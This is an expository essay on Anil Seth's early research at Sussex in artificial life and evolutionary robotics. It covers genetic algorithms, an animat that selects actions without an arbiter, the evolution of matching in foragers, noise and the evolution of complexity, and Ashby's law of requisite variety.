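# Anil Seth's early research in artificial life and evolutionary robotics at Sussex

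## Seth at Sussex and the question of the thesis

Anil Seth is a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, best known for his research on consciousness. His doctoral research, also at Sussex, was in artificial life, the study of living systems by building artificial versions of them, mostly in software. The method in the late 1990s was to evolve simple controllers for robots and simulated animals, then work out how those controllers produced behaviour. Seth's 2000 thesis, *On the relations between behaviour, mechanism, and environment*, examines how far an agent's behaviour and internal mechanisms can be understood as responses to its environment.

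### From Cambridge to COGS

Seth read natural sciences at Cambridge, starting with physics and ending with psychology. In an interview for the John Templeton Foundation's *probing the mystery of consciousness*, he remembers being taught the mind as "boxes and arrows", when a real brain is a mess of neurons. He preferred connectionism, the idea that psychological processes run on networks of simple neuron-like units, without explicit rules for handling symbols. He learned about it from *Microcognition*, a book that the philosopher Andy Clark had written partly at Sussex. Seth went there in the mid-1990s for a master's degree in knowledge-based systems, "already fixated on the problem of consciousness", as he wrote in *Who do you think you are?*.

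Husbands and O'Shea, in *Coevolution of Biological and Computational Sciences at Sussex*, trace the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences (COGS) to a teaching programme founded in 1974 by the vision researcher Max Clowes, the philosopher Aaron Sloman, the psychologist Alistair Chalmers and the philosophical psychologist Margaret Boden. In 1991 a group at COGS with biological interests, including Clark, formed the Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems group. In 1996 COGS and the university's centre for invertebrate neuroscience jointly created the Centre for Computational Neuroscience and Robotics, where people who studied the nervous systems of insects and molluscs shared laboratories and offices with people who built robots. Seth was one of the centre's earliest doctoral graduates. The biologists and roboticists both believed that studying relatively simple systems was the best way to understand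 how animals generate behaviour. Inman Harvey, one of the roboticists, told Times Higher Education that intellectual problem-solving was the wrong place to start in trying to understand what makes us human.

In *From COGS to Consciousness*, Seth recalls a master's course that was changing. Students still wrote backgammon programs in the logic language Prolog, but they also learned connectionism. Two newer ideas struck him more. The first was Harvey's attack on the notion of mental representation. Harvey argued that researchers can properly say one thing in the brain "represents" another in far fewer cases than they assume, and that they should probably stop using the word for a while. If brains do represent things, he held, that should be a conclusion of an explanation, not its starting point. The second idea was that neural networks should produce behaviour. Most connectionists had trained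 theirs to recognise and classify patterns, while Harvey, Phil Husbands and Dave Cliff were evolving networks that controlled robots. Seth stayed for a D.Phil. (the Sussex name for a Ph.D.) to work on this, and by the end he had, in his words, "the nagging feeling that I'd wandered far" from consciousness.

### The case for evolving controllers

In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (1992), Harvey, Husbands and Cliff argued that engineers would soon reach the limits of their methods. They started from the traditional way of building a robot's control system, which splits it into perception, planning and action and treats each part independently. The resulting systems were fragile and needed a lot of computation. Rodney Brooks at MIT had a better method. He built a controller in layers, each running from sensors to motors, and debugged the simple layers before adding more complex ones on top.

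The Sussex group objected that the difficulty of Brooks's approach grows with the number of possible interactions between modules rather than the number of modules. A designer who adds a module has to foresee how it will interact with every other module, and going from five modules to twenty raises the number of pairs from 10 to 190. Some of these interactions also happen through the environment, as when one module turns the robot and changes what another module's sensor picks up. The designer then faces either an intractable planning problem or the need for a creative leap that nobody can turn into a procedure.

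Evolution gets around this because nobody has to decide in advance how the behaviour should come about. If someone can score how well a controller performs, a computer can breed controllers towards higher scores. The group takes natural evolution as proof that this can work.

Brooks had proposed evolving programs in a high-level language, but Harvey and colleagues preferred to evolve networks of simple units with time delays and feedback loops. They argued that a high-level language builds in its designer's prejudices about which groupings matter, and so closes off paths that evolution might have taken. Their preference also reflected their view of an agent as a dynamical system, changing continuously in time and coupled to an environment that is another dynamical system. They rejected the picture of the brain as a computational system that takes in sensor readings and returns motor commands.

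The argument's point about interactions is sound, but its conclusion is a forecast, and the group soon hedged it. A section heading in the 1992 paper reads "Interesting robots are too difficult to design". In the longer version, *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics* (1993), Cliff, Harvey and Husbands changed "are" to "may be" and allowed that design by hand "should not be ruled out entirely". The existence proof is also qualified by "given appropriate resources", which is a large qualification because natural evolution had billions of years. The group's demonstrated results were more modest but still rather striking. Simulated robots with touch sensors and very coarse vision evolved to steer by sight, although the scoring function never explicitly required them to use visual input.

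The method did last. Husbands, Shim and colleagues (2021), in *Recent advances in evolutionary and bio-inspired adaptive robotics*, report evolving a robot's controller directly in transistor circuits. They had to evolve it in stages, first to avoid obstacles, then to approach a visual target in an empty space, and then to approach the target in clutter.

### How a genetic algorithm works

All this relies on a search method called the genetic algorithm. Suppose a robot's controller is a tiny network with four connections, and only the strength of each connection remains to be chosen.

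1. Write the four strengths as a list, for instance (0.2, −1.0, 0.7, 0.4). This list is the *genotype*. The program starts with a population of such lists, filled with random numbers.
2. Build a controller from each list, let it drive the robot for a while, and turn the result into a number, such as the distance covered without a collision. The rule that produces the number is the *fitness function*.
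3. Choose parents, favouring the fitter lists. This is *selection*. In one common scheme, a list's chance of becoming a parent is its own fitness divided by the total fitness of the population, so that lists scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4 have chances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent.
4. Cut two parents at the same point and join the front of one to the back of the other. This is *crossover*. If the second parent is (0.9, 0.3, −0.5, 0.1) and the cut falls in the middle, one child is (0.2, −1.0, −0.5, 0.1).
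5. Change a few of the child's numbers slightly at random, perhaps −0.5 to −0.46. This is *mutation*, and it supplies values that neither parent had.
6. Replace the old population with the children and return to step 2, often for hundreds of generations.

Early generations mostly perform very badly, but a list that does slightly better than the rest leaves more copies of its parts, so the average gradually rises. In the textbook version, genotypes have a fixed length, which limits the number of things evolution can adjust. Cliff and colleagues instead let genotypes grow, so that a simple controller could gradually turn into a more complicated one.

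Seth remarks that a genetic algorithm is more like breeding by farmers than natural selection, because it has a goal, which the experimenter chooses. The fitness function in the example measures only what the robot achieves, so steps 1 to 6 favour one kind of inner workings over another only through its effect on performance. This is mainly a convenience for an engineer, but it was Seth's reason for using the method. He wanted to know what sort of inner workings a given behaviour requires, and a designer who builds them by hand decides that in advance.

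### Behaviour and mechanism

Answering that question requires distinguishing behaviour from mechanism. *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, a 2002 conference paper by Seth that draws partly on the thesis, defines behaviour as "observed ongoing agent-environment interactivity" and mechanism as "the agent-side structure subserving this interactivity". Behaviour therefore involves both the animal and its environment, since there is no eating without food and no building a house without bricks. It also involves an observer, who decides where one behaviour stops and the next begins and what to call each. Two observers may divide the same activity differently, even though the animal's nervous system is the same.

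Seth's first illustration comes from Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour. Lorenz grouped the various ways a mother duck interacts with her ducklings as parenting behaviour, but he found that quite different stimuli set off the different actions. The actions have only the duckling in common, and the duckling is a single object for the person watching. Parenting is a good label for the behaviour, but the duck need not have a unit in her head that switches on and produces all these actions.

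Lorenz (1937), in *The Companion in the Bird's World*, describes an even starker case. A certain sea urchin performs an elaborate sequence of defence and flight whose only use is to escape starfish. One chemical in the starfish's mucus releases the entire sequence. "Escaping from a starfish" correctly describes what the urchin does, but the urchin does not need to be able to perceive a starfish as a thing to do this.

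The other illustration is the ant on the beach, from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. The ant follows one rule: if there is a clump of sand to the left, go right, and if to the right, go left. The clumps make its long path intricate, but someone watching from standing height cannot see them, so the path seems to require an intricate ant. Simon's ant is hypothetical, so it is not evidence about any actual insect, but one possible case is enough to show that complex behaviour does not entail a complex mechanism.

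In a footnote, Seth adds a human example from work by the psychologists Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes on how cricketers catch a high ball. A fielder can catch the ball without working out where it will land, by using α, the angle at which the fielder looks up at it. Ignoring air resistance, for a fielder standing exactly where the ball will come down, tan α = gt/2u, where g is gravity, t is the time since the ball left the bat and u is its horizontal speed. The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate, so its acceleration is zero. A fielder who runs so as to keep that acceleration at zero will reach the ball before it lands. An observer could describe this as predicting the landing point, but that description may not correspond to anything in the fielder.

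The fielder uses a feature of the world as it reaches the eye. Seth describes this with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, which means the set of cues that act as stimuli for a particular animal, as opposed to the environment an observer would describe. Observers name behaviours in terms of the environment they describe, but the mechanisms behind those behaviours respond to the Umwelt. To find the mechanism behind a named behaviour, a researcher has to work out how one environment maps onto the other, as Lorenz did for the duck.

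The name of a behaviour can still match the mechanism behind it. Seth cites a case in which Zoltán Biró and Tom Ziemke evolved networks for agents that had to find objects in a walled arena. Activity in the successful networks often fell into clusters that matched searching, tracking and avoiding rather well. The duck and the ant show only that nobody can assume such a match without looking inside the animal. Researchers can inspect an evolved network completely, which is much of the appeal of studying artificial animals.

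### An externalist thesis in two halves

Seth calls the project externalist, meaning that it is an attempt to explain what is inside an agent by its relations to what is outside. He takes the term from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose externalists include biologists who explain organs as adaptations, empiricist philosophers and behaviourist psychologists. Internalists, such as Noam Chomsky in psychology and D'Arcy Thompson in his biological work on growth and form, explain inner properties by other inner properties.

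Critics of both camps have long objected that the line between inside and outside is hard to justify. Seth responds by treating the line as a working choice. The modeller draws it somewhere, explains what falls inside by what falls outside, and can later redraw it to see whether the explanation changes. Artificial evolution suits this approach well, since selection shapes the controller to fit the surroundings. But Seth concedes that the designer must still specify some of the mechanism in advance, such as which sensors the agent has, and the environment does not explain those parts.

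Husbands and Hilary Buxton, who worked on computer vision, supervised the thesis. The examiners were Clark, whose book had drawn Seth to the subject, and Peter Todd, who had built simulations of very simple foraging creatures. In the first half of the thesis, Seth treats an agent's internal complexity as an adaptation to variability in its environment, using models from game theory and evolutionary robotics, and discusses how noise affects artificial evolution.

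The second half turns to optimal foraging theory, in which biologists assume that natural selection has made animals good at some measurable task, such as gathering energy, and calculate what the best forager would do. Seth instead used a genetic algorithm to find the best forager, and he modelled what each animal senses and how it moves from moment to moment. He called this "individual-based optimal situated modelling", a term that did not catch on. He used it to ask whether an animal needs a part dedicated to choosing between feeding, drinking and avoiding danger in order to do each at sensible times. He then applied the method to groups, studying how foragers get in one another's way and spread themselves over patches of food. He concluded that surprisingly simple mechanisms can support behaviours that biologists and psychologists were still arguing about, and that a choice that looks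 irrational in an animal on its own can be rational in a group.

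## Simulated animals that choose without a mechanism for choosing

Action selection is the problem of how an animal comes to do one thing rather than another at a given moment. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, illustrates it with a zebra that is short of food and water and can see a predator nearby. The zebra could graze, walk to the water hole or stand still to escape notice, but only one at a time. Seth's 1998 paper *Evolving action selection and selective attention without action, attention, or selection* describes a simulated animal that handles a simple version of this problem without any internal part that weighs the options and picks one.

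### The assumption of an arbiter

Toby Tyrrell separated action selection from perception, which classifies stimuli, and from motor control, which moves the body. He did not assume that a single central unit makes the decision, but he held that "there has to be some arbitration between different actions", since an animal that attempted several incompatible actions at once would send its muscles chaotic commands. His mechanism built on the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's hierarchy of centres in the nervous system, each responsible for a behaviour such as feeding or fighting. In Tinbergen's hierarchy, the winning centre alone determines the outcome. Tyrrell relaxed that rule so that several centres could influence it.

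The computer scientist Pattie Maes built agents out of "competence modules", each with conditions for running and an activation level that reflects its current relevance. The more active a module is, the more likely it is to influence what the agent does. The agent's choice of action emerges from interactions among the modules and between the modules and the environment.

Seth objected that both designs confused behaviour with mechanism by putting units for whole behaviours, such as feeding, inside the animal. He also thought Maes and Tyrrell had neglected perception. Maes reduced it to logical predicates, and Tyrrell, whose animal lived on a grid of squares, decided that more realistic sensing was not worth the time to build. Yet what an animal senses affects what it does next, which in turn changes what it senses. Seth argued that any explanation without an arbiter has to start from this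 loop.

Dimitri Lambrinos and Christian Scheier had already built a robot along these lines in 1995. It collected pegs, carried them to a base and visited a charging area. Several sensor-to-motor processes ran all the time, with no mechanism for choosing between them. But Lambrinos and Scheier had written each process by hand. Seth worried that writing one process for going home and another for recharging would reintroduce the observer's categories into the machine, so he let a genetic algorithm shape everything at once.

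### Eighteen links and two batteries

Seth's *animat* (the field's word for a simulated or robotic animal) moves about an open plane with three items of food, three of water and nine traps scattered within a 200 by 200 unit square. It has two batteries, one for food and one for water, which each start at 200 and lose one unit per time step. Touching food or water restores the corresponding battery to 200, and the item reappears somewhere else. The animat dies if it touches a trap or if both batteries run out.

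The animat has one wheel and three sensors on each side, with one sensor for each type of object. A sensor reads 0 when the nearest object of its type is 200 or more units away and 100 on contact, and the sensor on the object's side reads 20 per cent higher than the matching sensor on the other side. Three links run from each sensor to the wheel on the same side, making nine links per side. The two sides are mirror images. The links do not connect to each other, and there are no artificial neurons between the sensors and the wheels. An S-shaped function converts the sum of the nine outputs on each side into a wheel speed between −10 and 10.

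The design draws heavily on the work of the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who had imagined toy vehicles that seem purposeful although they are little more than sensors wired to wheels. When there is water to the animat's left, its left water sensor reads higher than its right. If the water links' output falls as the sensor reading rises, the left wheel turns more slowly than the right one and the animat turns towards the water. If the output rises instead, the animat turns away.

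A battery can change what a link does. If *s* is the link's output from its sensor reading alone and *B* is the battery level, the program first shifts the output by an amount that depends on γ, a number between −1 and 1, and then scales it by an amount that depends on α, a number between 0 and 1:

s′ = s + γB/2

s″ = s′ × (1 + α(B − 100)/100)

For example, a link might have an output of 40, on the scale from −100 to 100 that Seth uses to plot the links, with γ = −0.4 and α = 0.5. When the battery is at 50, the shift gives 40 − 10 = 30, and the scaling gives 30 × 0.75 = 22.5. When the battery is at 200, the shift gives 40 − 40 = 0, which stays 0 after scaling. The link therefore drives the wheel when the battery is low and has no effect when it is full.

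Each link needs nine whole numbers: six for the basic curve from reading to output, two for γ and α, and one for which battery affects the link. Nine links and two settings for the wheels' S-shaped functions make a genotype of 83 numbers. The genetic algorithm bred a population of 100 genotypes. An animat's score rose by (B₁ + B₂)/400 at every time step, where B₁ and B₂ are its two battery levels, and a life lasted at most 800 steps. The score doesn't specify when to eat, when to drink or which way to turn. Good animats took about 200 generations to appear, or two hours on a workstation of the time, and Seth tested the best one from generation 430.

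### How the animat behaved

Seth tested the animat against Tyrrell's list of what a selection mechanism should achieve. One requirement is persistence, which means that an animal that is equally hungry and thirsty should not dither between food and water. Seth put the animat between a cluster of three food items and a cluster of three water items, with both batteries at 100. It took all three food items and then crossed over to the water. The animat didn't dither, but this wasn't obviously good judgement, because the first item had already filled the food battery and the other two added very little while the water battery kept draining.

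Another item is interruption. The animat started 100 units from some food, and when it had covered 30 of them a trap appeared directly in its path. With both batteries at 150, it swerved round the trap and still reached the food. Seth then ran 20 trials at each of ten starting levels between 100 and 200. Animats with low batteries tended to hit the trap, and they avoided it more often as the level rose. Maes had called this pattern "varying attention", because a hungry animal seems to pay less attention to danger. It looks like a desperate animal taking a risk, but this animat had no reason to be desperate. At the lowest level it could run for another 100 steps, and at full speed the food was fewer than 40 steps away. (Seth notes that the test was unusually hard and that collisions were rare in ordinary runs.)

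To test for opportunism, Seth let the animat eat, so that it needed water more than food, and then placed a second food item at varying distances from its route to the water. He ran 20 trials at each of eight positions. The animat often detoured to eat when the food was close to the route, and did so less often when the food was further away. In a related demonstration, it went to the resource it needed more when food and water were equally near, but to the other when the one it needed more was too far away.

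An observer could describe all this as choosing between getting food, getting water and avoiding traps. Seth looked for parts of the links that corresponded to these options but found none. Each set of three links, whether from the food, water or trap sensors, depended on both batteries. How strongly an animat responded to food therefore depended partly on how much water it had, and no set of links was only for getting food.

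That mixture of batteries may owe nothing to selection. The encoding forces every link to take one battery or the other, depending on whether a single number is even or odd. If those numbers were random, any given set of three links would involve both batteries three times out of four, and all three sets would do so about 42 per cent of the time. The mixture still shows that an animat can do well without a clear division of labour, which is what Seth needed to show.

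The animat's sensors also do some of the sorting before the links act. They give the distance to the nearest food as a separate number, which real eyes do not. Seth named this as the next thing to change, on real robots. The animat's only action is moving, and it eats automatically on contact, so Tyrrell's worry about incompatible actions hardly arises. When two links push a wheel towards different speeds, their outputs add up to a compromise, but a zebra cannot compromise between grazing and running. Seth offered the model to show that an arbiter is unnecessary under these conditions, not as the best way to control an agent.

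### Selectors in the vertebrate brain

A simulated animal, then, can do without a dedicated selector. Real animals may still have one, and many of the contributors to a journal issue that Seth later helped to edit thought that vertebrates do. In the issue's introduction, *Modelling natural action selection*, Prescott, Bryson and Seth (2007) acknowledge that an animal may change from one pattern of behaviour to another without any identifiable switch inside it. But they also report a growing consensus that the basal ganglia, a group of linked structures deep in the brain of every vertebrate, are an important part of how vertebrates select actions.

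That view owes much to Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), who proposed in *The basal ganglia* that these structures evolved as a central device for settling conflicts over limited motor and cognitive resources. To count as a selector, they argued, a brain structure needs inputs about the animal's internal state and the outside world, a way to compute how urgent each available action is, and a way to resolve conflicts according to urgency. Its outputs must then let the winning action through and hold back the others. The basal ganglia appear to meet these conditions.

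Central selectors can also save wiring, and Tony Prescott suggests that this may have made them a "forced move" as brains grew. If each of 20 competing systems has to inhibit each of the others directly, the brain needs 20 × 19 = 380 connections. If each one only sends a signal to a central selector and gets one back, the brain needs 40. The Sussex group had used a similar calculation about interacting modules to argue against designing robots by hand. An animat with three types of sensor is too small for this to be a problem.

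Models of the basal ganglia also work in robots. Girard and colleagues put one in a Lego robot that had to keep itself supplied with two resources, a task close to the animat's. This robot dithered less than one that always carried out whichever action was most urgent. Research on such robots continues. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024) uses a robot modelled on a hungry rat to study how levels of the chemical dopamine affect selection.

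For vertebrates, I would give the anatomical evidence much more weight than any counterevidence from the animat. Evidence from disease supports the same conclusion, since Parkinson's disease and several other disorders of action involve these circuits.

The evidence is less settled on how central the selector is. In Paul Cisek's model, in the same issue, the cortex resolves most of the competition between reaching movements and the basal ganglia only bias the result. Mark Humphries and colleagues argue for another selector in the brainstem. The animat bears instead on Tyrrell's claim that arbitration is necessary.

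### Matching, alone and in groups

Seth also used these methods to explain choices that look like mistakes. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein observed that many animals divide their responses between options in proportion to the rewards they get from each, a pattern called the matching law. An animal that gets three quarters of its rewards from one lever makes about three quarters of its presses there. In *Rational Choice Theory*, Herrnstein restates the law as behaviour settling down when every option yields the same average reward. He adds that in some environments an animal could get more reward by doing something else.

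One common explanation is that matching is a side effect of a simple habit of shifting towards whatever has just paid better. Seth looked to competition instead, and to a concept from ecology called the ideal free distribution. This is the spread of foragers over patches of food at which none of them would gain by moving. In the version Seth used, each forager's intake on a patch is proportional to F/Nᵐ, where F is the patch's share of the food, N is the number of foragers there and m measures how much they interfere with one another. Nobody gains by moving when intake is equal on both patches, which gives

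N₁/N₂ = (F₁/F₂)^(1/m)

Suppose 100 foragers share two patches, with 60 per cent of the food on the first. If m = 1, the first patch should hold 60 foragers. If m = 0.3, crowding matters less and it should hold about 79. When m = 1, the distribution has the same form as the matching law, with foragers in place of responses. So an animal adapted to competing with others might still match in a laboratory where it has no competitors.

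*Evolving behavioral choice* (Seth, 1999) first showed that evolved agents could match without any dedicated choice mechanism. *The Ecology of Action Selection* (Seth, 2007) describes a version with grey and black food in detail. Black food always refilled an agent's single battery, while grey food did so with a probability of 1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0, depending on the condition. A small neural network controlled each agent. Agents evolved alone in half the conditions and in groups of three with identical genotypes in the other half. Group members could not fight or collide, but one could eat the item another was heading for.

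Seth then placed single agents at equal distances from one grey and one black item, 1,000 times each, and repeated the whole evolutionary process 12 times. Agents that had evolved in groups matched even though they were now alone, while agents that had evolved alone did not. When grey food provides a refill a third of the time, a matching agent picks it on about a quarter of trials and gets roughly 0.83 refills per choice, compared with 1 for an agent that always picks black.

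The agents from groups showed "a kind of matching", in the words of the subtitle of *Modelling group foraging* (2001), but it differed from Herrnstein's law in two ways. First, the agents divided their choices according to the probability of reward, which psychologists call probability matching. Herrnstein's law concerns the rewards an animal obtains, and when each choice of an option is rewarded with a fixed probability, an animal can satisfy the law only by always choosing the same option, unless the probabilities are equal. Second, the agents did not learn. Each condition had its own evolved population, so the match appears across populations, whereas Herrnstein's animals adjusted their own choices to the rewards they obtained.

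### Two sampling rules

In 2002, in work that drew partly on the thesis, Seth tested two rules that do adjust, ε-sampling and ω-sampling. Under both, a forager with two options mostly stays with one, occasionally tries the other, and uses its recent rewards to decide when to switch. Seth wanted to know whether a single rule could produce both the ideal free distribution in a population and matching in an individual. Populations of 100 ω-samplers spread over two patches roughly as the ideal free distribution predicts.

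He then tested single foragers on reward schedules borrowed from psychology. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available only after a delay, then stays available until the forager collects it. On a ratio schedule, every choice has a fixed chance of producing a reward. Some tests used interval schedules for both options, and others used an interval schedule for one and a ratio schedule for the other.

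Of the two rules, only ω-sampling produced both the ideal free distribution and matching. This corrects Frank Thuijsman and colleagues, who proposed in a 1995 study of foraging bees that ε-sampling could explain both.

The mixed schedule is the more informative test because matching is close to the best policy when both options run on intervals, so a rule that matches there needs no special explanation. On the mixed schedule, a forager usually does better by favouring the ratio option and visiting the interval option just often enough to collect what has built up. A lone ω-sampler matches anyway and gets less reward as a result. Seth got the same pattern whether he fixed the rule's two parameters or evolved them, so the result did not depend on fine tuning. But he wrote the rule himself, and evolution supplied at most those two numbers. The experiment therefore shows that one rule can produce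 both patterns, but leaves open whether competition is why real animals match.

Yael Niv and colleagues offered a different explanation in the same year. They evolved the learning rules of simulated bumblebees that foraged for nectar without competitors, and probability matching emerged as a by-product of learning well when rewards are uncertain. Competition is therefore not necessary for matching. Field studies could still distinguish the two accounts. If Seth is right, species with a long history of foraging alone should match less than species that forage in groups, a difference that Niv's account does not predict.

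## Noise, variable environments and the evolution of complexity

The animat and the foragers used simple mechanisms, but Seth also studied why evolution would produce more complicated ones. He hypothesised that variable environments favour complex organisms. *The evolution of complexity and the value of variability* (Seth, 1998) explores this hypothesis with two models, one of a robot that has to keep returning to a charger and the other of a population of players in a game. In both models, much of the variability came from noise, meaning random disturbances whose level an experimenter can adjust.

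### Floreano and Mondada's homing task

Seth took the robot's task from *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, by Floreano and Mondada, two roboticists in Lausanne. They used a Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot 55 mm across, in a walled arena of 40 by 45 cm. A tower of lamps in one corner was the only light in the room, and black paint covered the floor around it to a radius of about 8 cm. The robot had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and refilled instantly whenever the robot crossed the black paint. Each run ended after 150 steps at the latest. (With a real battery the experiment would have taken about six years.)

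The controller was a neural network with twelve inputs: eight infrared sensors that detect nearby walls, two light sensors, a sensor for the brightness of the floor, and the battery level. These fed five hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the outputs. The hidden units also had connections to one another, so their activity depended partly on what had just happened. Two output units set the speeds of the wheels. The genetic algorithm adjusted the strengths of the connections and the thresholds of the units, and the score at each step was

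Φ = V(1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the wheels and i is the reading of the most active infrared sensor, both between 0 and 1. A robot therefore scores well by moving fast and keeping away from walls. It scored nothing while it was on the paint, so the formula gives no direct reward for recharging. But a robot that averages 0.6 per step collects 30 points on one battery, and it could approach 90 by recharging until its time ran out.

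Evolution on the real robot took ten days and 240 generations. The best robot drove at nearly full speed and got back to the paint with about five steps of charge left. When Floreano and Mondada switched off the tower, it drove in circles for its last 18 steps. They also found a hidden unit whose activity varied with the robot's position and heading, and they took this as evidence of an internal map of the arena. Their measurements don't establish this, because they held the feedback between hidden units constant, so the unit's activity depended only on the current inputs. Light readings would vary with position and heading even without a map, since the only lamp was in a corner.

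### Evolving the robot under noise

In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, Seth evolved the same kind of controller for the same task in a simulation, where he could set the amount of noise exactly. Roboticists already added noise to simulations for another reason, which was that controllers that work on a simulated robot often fail on a real one. They call this the reality gap. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved Khepera controllers in simulations with no noise, with the level measured on the real robot, and with twice that level. The real robot's behaviour matched the simulation very well when the noise was at the measured level.

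Nick Jakobi then worked out a method for building simulations that leave out most of the world. Features that the behaviour may depend on get some noise, so that a controller has to tolerate small errors in the model. Features that are hard to model, or that exist only in the simulation, get so much noise that no controller can succeed by relying on them. Seth followed this method and modelled how the infrared sensors respond to walls, how the light sensors respond to the lamp and how the wheels move the robot. When a robot hit a wall, he had it reappear somewhere near the wall with a random change of direction and speed, rather than modelling the collision realistically.

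In the high-noise condition, Seth added noise to the robot's sensor readings and movements. Each controller went through twelve trials, and between trials he also varied the size of the arena, the size of the charging area and the light sensors' field of view. In the low-noise condition, nothing varied between trials and there was very little noise within them.

Robots from both conditions became equally fit and followed similar-looking paths in the normal arena. Seth then tested six robots from each condition in a low-noise simulation with either the black paint or the light removed. The six low-noise robots still drove in straight lines and turned at walls, which brings a robot back to the charging area often enough if the arena is predictable. The six high-noise robots changed their behaviour. Without the paint, they went to the corner and stayed near it as if searching. Without the light,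 they set off fairly straight but soon began to circle, much as Floreano and Mondada's robot had.

Seth also put one robot of each kind in a space without walls, where the charging area formed a full circle around the light. The low-noise robot reached the charging area only once in all the tests, and it seemed unable to turn without a wall to trigger the movement. The high-noise robot did considerably better and sometimes returned more than once, although it also had more trouble than usual.

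The robots' hidden units differed in ways that fit this behaviour. In the low-noise robots, they responded almost entirely to the infrared sensors and were nearly inactive in the no-wall test. The high-noise robots' units responded much more to the light, the floor and the battery. To check this, Seth fed short bursts of activity into some inputs while the others stayed quiet. More hidden units responded strongly to light and to battery level in the high-noise robots, and both differences were statistically significant. He concluded that these robots steered by the light and could act on an internal state that depended on the remaining charge, an explanation that does not require a map.

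The fittest high-noise networks worked without adjustment on real Khepera robots in a makeshift arena with wooden walls and a torch balanced at one corner. Like the simulated robots, the real ones searched and circled. The low-noise networks did not transfer well.

High noise also made evolution faster, even though it makes each controller's score less reliable. Seth offered what he called an informal speculation, based on a landscape in which every genotype has a location and the height of the ground there is its fitness. A population can get stuck on one hill because every small step leads down. He suggested that under heavy noise, driving straight and turning at walls stops working, so the hill for that strategy disappears and the population can head directly for the other one. The idea came from Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, who had shown that learning during an individual's lifetime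 can smooth a fitness landscape.

The robots support the hypothesis, but "complexity" is a loose term here. All twelve had the same network architecture, and Seth called some more complex because they combined more senses and their behaviour looked richer. The high-noise condition also changed many things at once. Perhaps the changing arena alone made the low-noise routine fail, and the sensor noise mattered little. Seth acknowledged that a more specific fitness function might have produced the searching robots without any noise.

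### Memory in a noisy game

In his other model, Seth measured the complexity of strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the iterated version, the same players meet repeatedly and can respond to earlier moves. A strategy that responds to the last *n* moves needs an instruction for each of the 2ⁿ possible sequences, so remembering two moves takes 4 instructions and remembering four takes 16. Seth let the genotypes vary in length, and their length reflected how complex the strategies had become.

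Noise might make memory useful because players that remember more can recover from accidental moves. A tit-for-tat player copies its opponent's last move, so it needs to remember only that move. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident happens. Suppose instead that both players also remember their own last move, and cooperate only if the two moves were the same. After the accident the moves differ, so both players defect, and because their moves then match, both go back to cooperating. Without accidents, both pairs would have kept cooperating, so the extra memory would have made no difference.

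Seth (1997), in *Interaction, uncertainty, and the evolution of complexity*, found that uncertainty favoured more complex strategies in an evolving population. Interaction between players also favoured them, by making the population more stable. But complex strategies declined disproportionately during major evolutionary upheavals. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, studied longer-memory strategies for a version of the game in which players move alternately and sometimes misread each other's moves.

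Longer memories can evolve even when they are not useful, because genotypes can also grow by drift, the build-up of changes that selection neither favours nor opposes. Seth's 2002 paper *Distinguishing adaptive from non-adaptive evolution using Ashby's law of requisite variety* reports that fitness statistics are remarkably bad at distinguishing useful growth from drift. One likely reason is that a player's score depends on which other strategies are present, so all players can improve without any score rising. Seth instead used Ashby's law, which comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

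### The law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby began with *essential variables*, his term for quantities such as body temperature that must stay within limits for an animal to survive. Environmental disturbances can push these variables out of range, and the animal's responses can prevent this. Ashby's law of requisite variety is that only variety in the responses can reduce variety in the outcomes.

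Suppose there are six possible disturbances and two possible responses, and that each response leads to a different outcome for every disturbance:

| Disturbance | Outcome of response 1 | Outcome of response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d |
| 2 | b | e |
| 3 | c | f |
| 4 | d | a |
| 5 | e | b |
| 6 | f | c |

An animal that always makes the same response ends up with all six outcomes. If it uses response 1 for disturbances 1 to 3 and response 2 for the rest, only a, b and c occur. Three is the fewest possible with two responses, because each outcome appears only once in a column and so can result from at most two disturbances. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, so getting a single outcome here would take six responses.

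An animal usually does not need to limit the possible outcomes to one. If outcomes a, b and c are survivable body temperatures and the others are not, two responses are enough. Seth adds that some variation in essential variables is useful, such as a faster heart rate before a fight.

Applied to the game, the law implies that a longer memory helps only if noise adds to the variety a player has to deal with and a wider range of responses can counter it. Whether these conditions hold depends on where noise enters the model. According to Seth, the law predicts where adding noise promotes the evolution of memory and where it does not, and so distinguishes adaptive growth from drift without using fitness. He also found evidence that noise can encourage drift. If noise blurs the link between genotype and behaviour, different genotypes perform alike and selection no longer favours one over another,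 so genotypes can grow longer without making players better adapted.

Researchers have continued to study where noise helps. In *Controller Noise and the Evolution of Exploration and Exploitation*, Ragusa, Schossau and Hintze (2019) added noise to the sensors, hidden states and outputs of evolved agents that had to explore and navigate. They found that low to moderate noise greatly improved the agents.

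### Godfrey-Smith's thesis and the meaning of "cognition"

Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose notion of externalism Seth had borrowed, defended a more general claim in his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*. His environmental complexity thesis holds that the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with environmental complexity. He defines complexity as variety, or having many different states, and function as the effect that explains why something is there, usually because selection favoured it. The thesis makes a complex environment necessary for cognition, but it doesn't imply that every complex environment will produce it.

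Godfrey-Smith sets two conditions for cognition to be worth having. Something that matters to the animal must vary, and the cues that reach the animal must be reliably related to it. If a snake were always nearby, an animal could always behave as if there were one. If snakes came and went but rustling grass had nothing to do with them, listening for rustling would be useless.

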